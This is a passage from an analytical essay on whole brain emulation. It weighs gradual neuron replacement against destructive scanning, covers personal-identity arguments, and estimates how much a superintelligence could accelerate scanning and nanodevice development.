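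The machines would stay outside the brain. Larger equipment would repeatedly split the frozen tissue in half, and robotic arms in eight sizes, from a metre long down to 100 nanometres, would pass the pieces along. Frozen tissue breaks cleanly, so little information should be lost at the cracks. The Cryonics article points out that this arrangement removes the limits on volume and heat, and 530 kilograms of machines would be nearly as practical as 53 grams. Devices for gradual replacement might have to fit into 12 cubic centimetres and run on about 2 watts. Frozen tissue also keeps for the three years the process takes, whereas thawed tissue would decay.

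Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, describes a faster method, in which an array of tiny probes feels the surface of the brain atom by atom. The probes are 100 nanometres apart, and each covers its own square in steps of a tenth of a nanometre. That makes a million points, which a probe reading ten million points a second would cover in 0.1 seconds. The machine then removes a layer one nanometre thick and starts again:

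1 nm ÷ 0.1 s = 10 nm per second ≈ 0.86 mm per day

A brain 100 millimetres thick would take about 116 days to read, which Merkle rounds to 100. An array 100 millimetres square would need a trillion probes and would produce about 10¹⁹ readings a second, so computers would have to compress the data as fast as it arrived. Nobody can build such an array today, but the calculation shows that the physical limits on reading preserved tissue are much looser than those on working inside a living head.

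Merkle's plans also weaken the claim that one technology includes the other. He imagines robots two micrometres wide that tunnel through the blood vessels of a frozen brain and come within about 20 micrometres of every point in it. But he expects medical companies to develop nanorobots for living patients first, and thinks supporters of cryonics will probably have to pay for a version that works in frozen tissue. A robot designed to drift through warm blood and run on glucose would not work at liquid nitrogen temperature. A chemically fixed brain would be warmer, but its blood does not flow and its proteins are bound together, which could block robots meant to travel inside cells.

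Adapting the robots should still be far easier than inventing them. Alternatively, as Chalmers pointed out, the devices could learn from the living brain without replacing any of it. So Sandberg and Bostrom are probably right that anyone able to do gradual replacement could also scan a brain without it, though perhaps not with the same machines.

### From a scan to a working model

Their conclusion is about scanning, but an upload also needs accurate rules for how neurons behave. They suggest getting these rules from laboratory experiments on neurons, combining them with large-scale scans, and using the resulting models to choose further experiments.

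Eth, who expects every method of emulation to need nanoscale probes, doubts that this would be enough. Neurons process information in their branches and axons as well as their cell bodies, and can influence each other through electric fields without any synapse. Many of these discoveries surprised neuroscientists, and Eth expects more surprises, which scans and experiments on neurons in a dish could miss.

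If Eth is right, the gap between the routes would narrow but not close, because they would use the probes differently. For destructive scanning, scientists could use probes to work out the rules in animals and a few volunteers, then apply those rules to people who had never had a probe. Gradual replacement needs a device at every neuron of every patient, and the device has to take over the neuron's function as well as monitor it.

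Eth may also be too pessimistic about other instruments. Biologists have worked out the structure of many molecules with electron microscopes and fluorescent labels, neither of which requires a nanoscale machine. There is good evidence that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, but that doesn't mean only a probe inside the cell can reveal it.

Carboncopies has a platform that offers an inexpensive way to test how much a given set of measurements can recover. It generates artificial neural circuits whose wiring and function are completely known. Researchers can give a reconstruction method the kind of data that a microscope or a recording would provide, then compare its reconstruction with the original circuit. A method that failed this test would be unlikely to work on a brain, but passing would be weaker evidence that it would work, because the artificial circuits contain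 only features that their designers already know about.

### What a living neuron offers

Researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone can infer a neuron's function from its structure. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which Sebastian Seung argued that a complete wiring map could reveal the brain's computations, and the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon replied that the relationship between structure and function was not so straightforward.

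Gradual replacement might succeed even if Movshon is right. A device can send a living neuron a signal, measure the response and adjust its model of that neuron. If the model fails in a new situation, the device can run more tests later. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Devices for gradual replacement would collect a lot of this data from the brain that engineers want to copy. The neuroscientists surveyed about memory were also more optimistic about emulations that could use such recordings.

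Working in small steps also makes mistakes easier to trace. Suppose the update rules are slightly wrong in a way that disturbs sleep. If the trouble starts after surgeons have replaced 1% of the neurons, they can return control to the living cells and look for the cause in a small part of an otherwise healthy brain. In a destructive upload, every neuron would have the same flaw from the start, and engineers would have no healthy brain to compare it with. A living brain may also adapt to small faults, as it often does to a slow-growing tumour.

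Gradual replacement may also be easier to fund. The Cryonics article predicts that simple devices, such as one that clears fatty deposits from arteries, could lead step by step to devices that repair almost anything. Each improvement would help patients and earn money. An artificial neuron that could replace cells lost to a stroke would be valuable even if nobody wanted to be uploaded, whereas an unfinished destructive scan would not help the person scanned.

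This argument is weakest when the model is wrong. A destructive upload is software, so engineers can pause it, correct it and start again from the same scan as often as they like. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, cite Carl Shulman's suggestion that experiments on willing copies could solve many technical problems, and add that this is less feasible while much of the person is still in a biological brain. In gradual replacement, a mistake in the model harms the patient. But if emulations are conscious, a failed copy may be harmed too, and destructive scanning would then only move the harm to someone else.

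### A prosthesis that takes over

Sotala and Valpola propose a gradual transfer that does not require copying any neurons. They would connect the brain to an "exocortex", an artificial extension that learns to work with the cortex as closely as the brain's two halves work together. As the person aged and the cortex deteriorated, the exocortex would take over more of the cortex's work, until the person existed only in the device.

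The proposal assumes that the whole cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, that scientists understand the algorithm well enough to build something compatible, and that the cortex can move information between areas. Some evidence supports a common algorithm. When experimenters connected the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to represent images. People can also learn to see, to a limited extent, through a display that stimulates the tongue. Memories seem to move, since the hippocampus forms them and the cortex gradually takes them over.

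That last example is weaker than it looks, because the hippocampus and cortex evolved to work together and an exocortex would be new to both. Adult brains are also less flexible than those of young animals. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that an adult who loses the area for colour vision may never see colours again, though they attribute this to specialisation rather than a different algorithm.

An exocortex would need a much simpler interface than neuron-by-neuron replacement. Between 200 and 250 million axons join the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola guess that an exocortex would need a similar number of connections, or at least millions. Replacing neurons in random order would require 85 trillion connections at the halfway point, about 400,000 times as many as 200 million. Still, Neuralink's first human implants have only about 1,000 connections, and learning to use an exocortex's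 connections would probably take months or years.

An exocortex would be easier mainly because it would not copy the original brain. It would learn only what the person used while connected to it, so a memory that never came up might be lost when the old cortex died. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count this kind of extension as emulation, and describe it as a transition to a "posthuman state". The rest of the brain would also need replacing, including the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons.

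### Recording in life and scanning after death

The routes can also be combined. Merkle suggests a procedure for testing whether a scanning method works on people:

1. Nanorobots record every nerve impulse in the brain of a terminally ill volunteer.
2. Engineers build an emulation from the recordings.
3. After the volunteer's legal death, technicians preserve and scan the brain.
4. Engineers build another emulation from the scan and compare the two.

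If the emulations match, the scanning method is probably reliable, and later patients may not need the nanorobots. Merkle would not run the emulation built from the scan, because it might be a damaged person who had never agreed to the experiment. Running it is also unnecessary, since engineers can compare the emulations as stored data.

Recordings and scans can also each supply information the other lacks. Merkle gives the example of a circuit that fires when at least two of its three inputs are on. Suppose that during the recording the third input is never on together with exactly one of the others. The recording will then match a two-input circuit that fires when both inputs are on. A scan would show the third wire, although it might not show the firing rule. Someone with both would at least know that the third input needed more testing, and nanorobots able to inject signals could do this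 while the brain was alive.

Merkle's version needs nanorobots throughout the brain, so it requires much of the technology for gradual replacement. A more modest version would record only a sample. If each electrode picked up ten neurons, 8.6 million electrodes could cover one neuron in every thousand. At 60,000 picowatts for each amplifier, the total would be

8.6 million × 60,000 picowatts ≈ 0.5 watts

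which is well within the 2-watt budget. The sample would show how structure relates to behaviour in this particular person, and engineers could use that relationship to interpret the scan of the other neurons. Nobody knows whether one neuron in a thousand would be enough, but the hardware would be much closer to what exists today.

Gradual replacement could in turn borrow from scanning if surgeons chemically preserved and imaged the tissue they removed instead of discarding it. The images would record silent synapses and other details that the devices had missed, in case a fault appeared years later. This would work best when surgeons removed compact regions, because a neuron removed by itself would leave behind the other side of most of its synapses.

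### Why someone might choose the harder route

Many people prefer gradual replacement because they think they would survive it. Sandberg and Bostrom quote the scientist J. D. Bernal, who wrote as early as 1929 that replacing a brain cell with a synthetic one "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

Chalmers defends this view with the case of Dave, whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain every month for 100 months with circuits that work exactly the same way.

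1. Each month, the person after the operation is the same person as before it.
2. If that is true every month, the person at the end is the same as the person at the start.
3. So Dave survives.

Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person's existence. Surgeons could use smaller steps, so the critic eventually has to say that replacing a single neuron can do this, even though people lose neurons all the time. Chalmers thinks the case is strongest if Dave stays awake, because a single stream of consciousness then continues through the whole procedure.

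There is a reason to doubt that a person would survive destructive scanning. If a scan left a man named Dave unharmed, there would be a biological Dave and a digital one, and most people would say that the biological one was Dave. It is hard to see why destroying him would make the digital one Dave. Chalmers is inclined to think that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it, and he calls gradual uploading the safest form.

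The philosopher John Searle argued that gradually replacing a patient's neurons with artificial ones would make their conscious experience fade. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because the patient would go on talking and behaving normally while being badly mistaken about their own experience. But the patient's behaviour is no evidence either way, since a patient whose artificial neurons all produce the right output will report feeling fine whether or not their experience has faded. Searle's objection would also apply to a destructive upload, so it weakens the case for gradual replacement without strengthening the case for destructive scanning.

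Derek Parfit imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells, and a second range in which they replace the person's memories. When he combined the two, the far end of the range was a different person. Each step is as small as Dave's, so small steps alone cannot guarantee survival. Chalmers can reply that Dave's memories and character stay the same throughout, but that is true only if the artificial neurons are perfect. If they have small errors that build up, Dave's operation starts to resemble Parfit's combined case.

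Parfit thought there might be no answer to exactly where along such a range one person becomes another. He held that what matters is psychological continuity, not strict identity. Someone who agrees should choose whichever route copies the mind more accurately.

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement and destructive scanning are equivalent for personal identity. They assume that both work perfectly and produce networks of artificial neurons that are identical down to the last atom. They first compare destructive scanning with replacing every neuron at once. These differ mainly in distance, since an artificial neuron might sit 10 to 100 micrometres from the one it replaces, while a scanned copy might be across the room. It would be strange if a person survived a move of 100 micrometres but not one of three metres, and any cut-off in between seems arbitrary. They then make the same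 argument about speed to link replacement all at once with gradual replacement. They conclude that people survive both routes or neither, and they favour the view that people survive both.

Wiley and Koene's argument about total distance is unconvincing. They add up the tiny moves in gradual replacement and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, since 86 billion moves of 10 micrometres make 860 kilometres. It is unclear why this sum should matter, because no single neuron's function moves more than a fraction of a millimetre.

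A defender of gradual replacement can also say that what matters may be that a working brain exists at every stage and passes its activity on to the next, not the distance or speed involved. This view sets no exact limit on how fast the replacement can be, just as there is no exact second at which dusk becomes night. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees that day and night are different, whereas the dispute here is over whether the two routes differ at all. Their reply is fair, and the defender still needs some reason, beyond intuition, to think that the intermediate stages matter.

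| What a person needs in order to survive | Accurate destructive upload | Accurate gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing memories and character | Survives | Survives |
| The same living brain | Dies | Dies, perhaps at no definite moment |
| An unbroken stream of consciousness | Probably dies | Survives |
| To be the closest successor to the original | Survives | Survives |

Only one of these views gives a reason to prefer gradual replacement. Still, many philosophers doubt that a person would survive being copied. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

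Even a moderate doubt could justify choosing a riskier operation. Suppose someone cares only about surviving and is sure that a successful gradual replacement would achieve that. Let p be the probability they give to dying in a destructive upload that works perfectly, and let G and D be the chances that the gradual and destructive procedures work. Gradual replacement is the better bet if

G > (1 − p) × D

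If p is 30% and D is 90%, gradual replacement is worth choosing when its chance of working is above 63%. The worry that a person needs a living brain doesn't belong in p, because it counts equally against both routes.

### Which route is easier

Destructive scanning needs fewer new technologies than gradual replacement. Researchers have already preserved, imaged and traced the whole brain of a fly, and Schons thinks the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Nobody has taken even one neuron in an intact brain through all the steps of gradual replacement. Eth's argument may mean that both routes have to wait for better probes, but gradual replacement would need many more probes, and more capable ones.

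Destructive scanning would probably also take less time and money per brain once both technologies existed, though this is less certain. A microscope or an array of probes can scan one brain after another, while the devices for gradual replacement stay in the patient. The synaptobot design calls for 242 trillion devices per person, compared with about a trillion reusable probes in Merkle's scanner. Adding machines can also speed up scanning, whereas surgeons would have to wait weeks to see whether each group of artificial neurons was learning properly. However, the devices used in gradual replacement might also run the finished model, while a destructive upload needs a separate computer with tens of thousands of chips.

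Gradual replacement seems less likely to fail unnoticed than destructive scanning, at least with today's scanning methods. If engineers discover that they need to measure another kind of molecule, they can still measure it in any neuron that is alive. A scan that recorded every molecule would remove much of this advantage, because it would capture the brain's entire structure. It still wouldn't capture the brain's activity, so the safest destructive procedure would include recordings of activity made during life. With those recordings, destructive scanning could well be less risky than gradual replacement, since engineers could check the emulation against the person's own brain activity and correct it as often as necessary.

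## How far a superintelligence could speed up destructive scanning

At the current pace, nobody is likely to emulate a human brain by destructive scanning for decades. Schons thinks the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates are optimistic because they assume that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons allows another 20 to 50 years for a human brain. A superintelligence could save much of this time, but how much depends on which steps take up the time.

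### Four kinds of bottleneck

| Bottleneck | Examples | What more intelligence does |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Tracing neurons, fitting models, designing instruments | Removes most of the delay |
| Experiments | Growing neurons, comparing emulated mice with living ones | Reduces the number of experiments, but cannot make a cell grow much faster |
| Manufacturing | Microscopes, laboratory robots, stains, computers | Improves designs and automates factories, which still take time to build things |
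| Physical limits | Diffusion, the light available per voxel, information missing from the tissue | Leaves the limit alone, but may find a method that it affects less |

Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that money helps with some bottlenecks much more than others. Investors can pay for more microscopes or computers, but money does less for a project that lacks understanding, which is where a superintelligence would help most. Neither can do much to shorten an experiment that takes three months because the cells need that long.

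Physical limits are often less of an obstacle than they look, because a different procedure can get around them. Cryoprotectant takes about ten months to soak into a whole fixed brain from outside, but only about half an hour if technicians first cut the brain into slabs one millimetre thick. The chemical then has to travel half a millimetre instead of 60, and because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, this takes 1/14,400 of the time. Expansion microscopy similarly gets around the resolution limit of light by enlarging the tissue.

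### What happens when only part of the work gets faster

Suppose that a fraction p of a project's time goes on work that an AI can do s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, researchers on a 40-year programme might spend 80% of the time thinking and 20% waiting for experiments and equipment.

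| Speed of thinking | Years of thinking | Years of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 times faster | 3.2 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Thinking ten times faster saves almost 29 years, and unlimited speed saves only about three more. Nobody has measured how much of the work in brain emulation is thinking, so the 80% is only an example.

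The formula's assumption that the eight years of waiting are fixed is too pessimistic. Some of that time would go on experiments that a better scientist would skip, and some on experiments run one after another that could be run in parallel. If a superintelligence could get the same knowledge from a quarter of the waiting, the programme would take two years. The minimum is the time needed for the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before.

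### What AI has done for tracing

Within destructive scanning, AI has so far made the most difference in tracing neurons. But in the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a mouse brain, proofreading still made up at least about 96% of the combined cost of proofreading and imaging.

If PATHFINDER's 84-fold speed-up held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $83 million and $250 million instead of billions. The combined cost of imaging and proofreading would fall only 20- to 50-fold, because imaging would cost as much as before. Imaging would rise from a few percent of the total to roughly half or more, and better tracing software could do little to reduce the remaining cost.

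Software alone cannot bring the cost of a complete map of a mouse brain down to the $100 million that Schons now suggests, since the Wellcome Trust expected imaging to cost at least twice that. Reaching $100 million also depends on cheaper microscopes and protein barcodes.

At PATHFINDER's pace, proofreading a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours. At $12 to $35 an hour, roughly the wage implied by the mouse estimate, that would cost $200 billion to $600 billion. A superintelligence would do the work itself and pay for computing instead of wages. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the bottleneck would then probably disappear. That seems right for the labour, but storage would still cost money. Storing ten exabytes of compressed images would cost about $2.4 billion a year in a commercial cloud, or $100 million to $500 million on purpose-bought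 hardware, according to an appendix to the memo.

Software also cannot recover tissue that the microscope never recorded. If a section is missing, a superintelligence can match each axon on one side of the gap to its most likely continuation on the other. It will be right more often than a person would, but it has to guess when two axons are equally likely matches.

### The memo's schedule

The memo contains the most detailed estimate of how long a human emulation would take if a superintelligent AI existed tomorrow. It assumes that analysis would take almost no time and counts the remaining physical steps.

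| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Test on mice | 2–4 months | At least one or two rounds of scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue |

The steps must mostly happen in this order, because a mouse emulation needs update rules and nobody should scan a person before the method works on mice. The memo's estimate for the total is about six months at best, with roughly $10 billion of equipment, and more realistically over a year. The best case requires every step to succeed the first time. A careful team might also test the method on monkeys before a human.

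To find the update rules, the AI could either have laboratories measure neurons grown in a dish or simulate the molecules at a synapse. The memo estimates that, with today's algorithms, a simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory measurement. But a simulation gives more information, since it shows every molecule at every moment, while a fixed neuron shows only the moment it died. An appendix suggests that 10 to 100 times fewer simulations might therefore be enough.

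A superintelligence could choose better laboratory experiments and better simulations. It could also improve the simulation algorithm so that each run needs less computation, but each laboratory experiment would still involve growing and imaging real cells.

By the appendix's figures, 100,000 simulations would take between 1 billion and 100 billion hours on an H100 chip. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If all of them were used only for this, the simulations would take between about a day and three and a half months. With an algorithm 1,000 times more efficient, a single large company could run even the slower case.

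But a simulation is only as accurate as its inputs, such as how many copies of each molecule a synapse contains and how strongly those molecules bind to one another, so the memo includes at least one batch of real neurons to check the results. The memo allows three to six months for two batches if simulation works well, and six to twelve months for three or four batches if it doesn't.

### Testing the schedule

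The three lower estimates add up to seven months, not six, and the upper ones add up to 20. The one-month discrepancy is small, but there are larger reasons to think the schedule could be too short or too long.

Some steps might go faster. Laboratories could start a new batch of neurons every week, so they would wait one to three months for mature cells only once, unless a result called for a new kind of cell. They could also use mature neurons from animals or from tissue removed during surgery. The memo describes several weeks of chemical preparation as a hard minimum for the human scan, but its appendix gives four to five days for each cubic millimetre of tissue, and with enough equipment technicians could prepare all the pieces at once.

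Testing learning is likely to take longer. Suppose engineers want to know whether an emulated mouse still learns normally after six months. An emulation running at five times normal speed could get there in five weeks, but the living mice used for comparison would need all six months. Researchers could start observing those mice on the first day, so they would have to wait only once, but this one test would still take as long as the memo's entire best case. For a person, the important changes might take years to show.

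The assumption that everything works the first time is also hard to accept, because nobody has carried out the procedure on any animal. If each attempt at a stage had an even chance of success, each stage would take two attempts on average, and the total would rise from 7–20 months to 14–40 months. A second attempt at the human stage would also need a second person's brain.

The $10 billion also looks tight. With the fastest light microscopes, imaging a human brain takes about 16,000 microscope-years per round of staining. If the whole $10 billion went to microscopes, it would buy 40,000 to 57,000 of them at $175,000 to $250,000 each. They would finish one round in three and a half to five months, and five rounds in about a year and a half to two years. Finishing in the memo's two months would require much cheaper microscopes, which is possible, since an appendix estimates that the components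 of each one cost only $50,000 to $100,000.

The microscopes also have to be built. According to the appendix, the world currently produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so 40,000 would be about a century's output. The schedule assumes that factories build them while researchers are still working on the update rules. That saves time, but it means choosing a design before the mouse tests have shown what the microscopes need to measure.

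The appendices deserve some caution because the AI model Claude wrote most of them. One calculates how much laboratory space the swollen tissue would fill. It gives a cubic millimetre of brain, expanded 16-fold in each direction, as a block 16 centimetres wide with a volume of four litres. The correct figures are 1.6 centimetres and four millilitres. The appendix therefore puts the gel in process at any one time at 25 to 30 cubic metres, when the entire expanded brain would fill only five. This mistake makes the project look harder than it is but doesn't affect the schedule. The memo's main text also describes a projected four-year scan of a mouse brain as if it had already happened.

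The memo deals with nanorobots in a single aside ("something something nanobots?"), whose author admits to not having tried hard to think of other methods. The reason given for scepticism is that any method has to extract petabytes of information from the brain. That is a weak reason. By the memo's own estimate, a brain's wiring comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, and devices that took 30 days to send it out would need a rate of

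1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6.5 billion bits per second

This is less than a five-hundredth of the rate needed to report every neuron's spikes in compressed form. The amount of information is a serious problem for a scanner outside the head, but a much smaller one for devices already next to the synapses. It is harder to say whether anyone could build such devices.

Nanotechnology might not shorten the scan of a preserved brain by much. Merkle's array of probes would take about 116 days, near the top of the memo's range for the human scan. But it would record every molecule, so nobody would have to decide in advance which ones mattered.

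### Diminishing returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a much slower forecast. Amodei applies an idea from economics to intelligence. Once an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help, and extra intelligence similarly stops being useful once something else is in short supply. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, restrictions imposed by people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

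The memo's schedule does not account for legal permission. The best time to preserve a brain is before the heart stops, but the law does not allow this. An AI that respected the law would have to wait for legislators to change it or work with brains preserved after death.

Amodei expects AI to increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His main reason is that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that a shortage of skill limits progress. Many discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. But he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments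 take time and some must be done in sequence.

Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably keep it from happening in the five to ten years he discusses. This is a little surprising given his other numbers, because at ten times the normal pace, Schons's date in the late 2040s would be about two years away, or about seven with the full 50-year delay. Amodei must expect either that uploading needs more than 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress or that society will hold it back, but he does not say which.

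Amodei is also describing an AI less capable than a superintelligence. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans. Another commenter points to a footnote that partly answers this. In it, Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because other things will be in short supply by then.

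Once the analysis needed for destructive scanning takes almost no time, making the AI smarter will not speed it up. A smarter AI could still help by finding a shorter chain of experiments, or an instrument that makes some of them unnecessary. Nobody can say how short the chain could get, because that depends on future inventions.

### Quick checks and slow checks

AI's record so far fits this picture. It has settled several famous open problems in mathematics, where a correct answer can be very hard to find but easy to check. A counterexample to a conjecture, for example, may take decades to find but only minutes to verify.

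Medicine has been slower. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and published results from an early trial in patients in 2025. The drug still has to get through larger and longer trials before regulators can approve it, because doctors have to see how it affects patients' lungs, however good the AI's reasoning was.

Some checks in destructive scanning are quick, while others can take as long as the process they test. Software can check a traced neuron against its protein barcode in moments, but testing a rule for how synapses change over an hour takes at least an hour. It would take years to establish whether an emulated person remains recognisably the same over several years, unless shorter tests turned out to predict this reliably.

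The comparison with a drug is probably too pessimistic, though. Amodei points out that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs have small effects, which only a large study can detect. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. A first emulation might similarly be an obvious success, or more likely an obvious failure, within days. Small errors in personality would take longer to find because they would be as hard to detect as the effects of a weak drug.

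A few years seems a better guess than six months for a first human emulation, even with a superintelligence that has money, laboratories and legal permission from the start. It could happen within a year if the update rules are simple enough to calculate. If they depend on slow processes that nobody has yet noticed, it could take much longer.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that the last steps might come suddenly. If fast scanners and large computers already exist when researchers learn enough about how neurons work, researchers could move quickly from emulating the brains of simple animals to emulating human brains.

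### Could a superintelligence skip the scan?

A superintelligence could try to avoid scanning by deducing a person's brain from what the person has said, written and done, but Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that this is unlikely to work. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, each with its own strength, and its 10¹¹ neurons could be paired in 10²² ways. Even a recording of everything a person saw, heard and did over a lifetime would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 25 terabytes.

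At first sight these numbers are fairly close, since they allow about two bits for every synapse. But someone also has to work out which neurons each synapse connects. Picking 10¹⁴ pairs out of 10²² takes about

log₂(10²² ÷ 10¹⁴) ≈ 27 bits per synapse

or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bits altogether, 13 times more than the recording contains. With the memo's estimate of 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, the gap is 85-fold.

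Asking the person questions would be too slow a way to collect 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits of information. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so at one answer per second it would take more than 500 million years.

The argument treats every synapse as independent, but genes and development make all human brains alike in many ways, and neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. A superintelligence that had studied many scanned brains would already know what they have in common and would need to learn only how a new one differs. Nobody knows how many bits that would take, but it could be far fewer than 10¹⁵. If it were below 10¹⁴, counting bits would no longer rule the idea out.

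Even then, the recording would have to contain the right information about the person's brain. Most of a lifetime's video shows streets, rooms and other people, which reveal little about the synapses of the person wearing the camera. The recording would also leave out any memory that never affected what the person said or did, and the AI could only fill that gap with a plausible guess.

The argument also applies only to records of behaviour. If devices recorded every neuron's spikes, they would collect 2 × 10¹⁴ bits in less than a minute, even after compression. This recording could reveal a lot about how the neurons connect, but it would require implants throughout the brain.

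Ordinary records could still be useful alongside a scan. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using them as a benchmark for normal function. An engineer could give the emulation a situation from the person's past and compare its response with what the person did. Twenty-five terabytes of records would be too little to build a brain from but enough for a very large number of such tests.

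## Whether a superintelligence could build the devices for gradual replacement

Gradual replacement needs devices that can work inside a living brain, learn how a neuron behaves and then take over from it. Someone who expects a superintelligence to build them is making four separate claims:

1. The devices would break no physical law.
2. A practical series of steps leads from today's tools to the devices.
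3. A superintelligence could get through those steps quickly.
4. Doctors could show that the devices are safe in a living human brain.

People often mistake an argument for one of these claims as an argument for the next. Fusion power, for example, breaks no physical law, and physicists have had reactor designs for decades, but the engineering has turned out to be extremely hard.

### What the laws of physics allow

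Living cells are good evidence that machines a micrometre across can do complicated work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give several examples in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book on the dangers of superintelligence. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside neurons, takes up to 200 steps a second. Algae a micrometre wide run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes, which are found in every living cell, follow coded instructions and can build an enormous variety of proteins from about 20 kinds of parts.

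Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers could do much better than biology. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so it rarely produces a machine that is useless until complete. Freely rotating wheels, for example, seem to have evolved only three times, always at the scale of molecules. Proteins also hold their folded shape mostly through forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell around a pressure tank made of diamond or a similar crystal. In theory, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells.

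These comparisons are weaker evidence about an artificial neuron, which would have to sense, calculate and signal on about 23 picowatts. That limit rules out some designs, but no known physical law rules out all of them.

### Molecular manufacturing and its critics

Most designs for nanorobots assume molecular manufacturing, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. The Cryonics article explains how such machines could join two molecules, A and B, in a vacuum:

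1. An arm positions a tool over one hydrogen atom on A. The tool ends in a carbon atom with a free bond, which attracts hydrogen very strongly.
2. The tool pulls the hydrogen atom off and leaves a free bond on A.
3. Another tool does the same to B.
4. The arms bring the two free bonds together, and A and B join.

In a vacuum, such reactive pieces touch only what the arm brings to them, whereas in a liquid they would bond with the first thing they touched. The arm has to be accurate to about the length of a chemical bond, or it will pull off the wrong atom.

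Drexler imagined factories of these arms, with conveyors to carry the parts and larger arms to join small parts into bigger ones. A moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often. He estimated that each arm could perform about a million steps per second and make errors about as rarely as a computer's switches do.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought this was impossible. He and Drexler debated it in letters published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley originally objected that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. An arm would hold a whole molecule, and the bonds inside the molecule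 would keep its other atoms in place.

Smalley then made a better objection, which was that two molecules will usually react if a machine pushes them together, but often in the wrong way. Enzymes get the right reaction by surrounding the molecules with a precisely shaped group of atoms, but the enzymes he knew of worked only in water, where nobody can build a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably without enzymes to be "a very, very short list". Drexler answered that atoms built around the reaction site could do much of what an enzyme does, and that a designer could always choose a different reaction.

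This part of the dispute is about whether a practical path exists, which letters could not settle. Drexler's argument required only that enough reactions work to build a useful factory. Smalley was right that nobody had shown by experiment that enough of them do.

Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of American nanotechnology research, which led to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee accepted that molecules can assemble themselves into simple materials and devices, but warned that errors build up in complex ones. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is

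(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A carbon device of half a cubic micrometre, with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre, contains about 50 billion atoms. If a machine placed them one at a time, half the devices would be perfect only if the chance of misplacing each atom were about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Factories avoid this problem by testing small parts before joining them and by designing products that still work with a few faults.

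The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such factories could carry out, or their error rates, speed or efficiency. It had seen theoretical arguments that they could work but no experimental results, so it recommended experiments.

### What chemists have built

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build such a factory out of diamond-like materials. The Lifeboat Foundation published Freitas's estimate that a simple desktop nanofactory would take 16 years and cost about $900 million. He added that it could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

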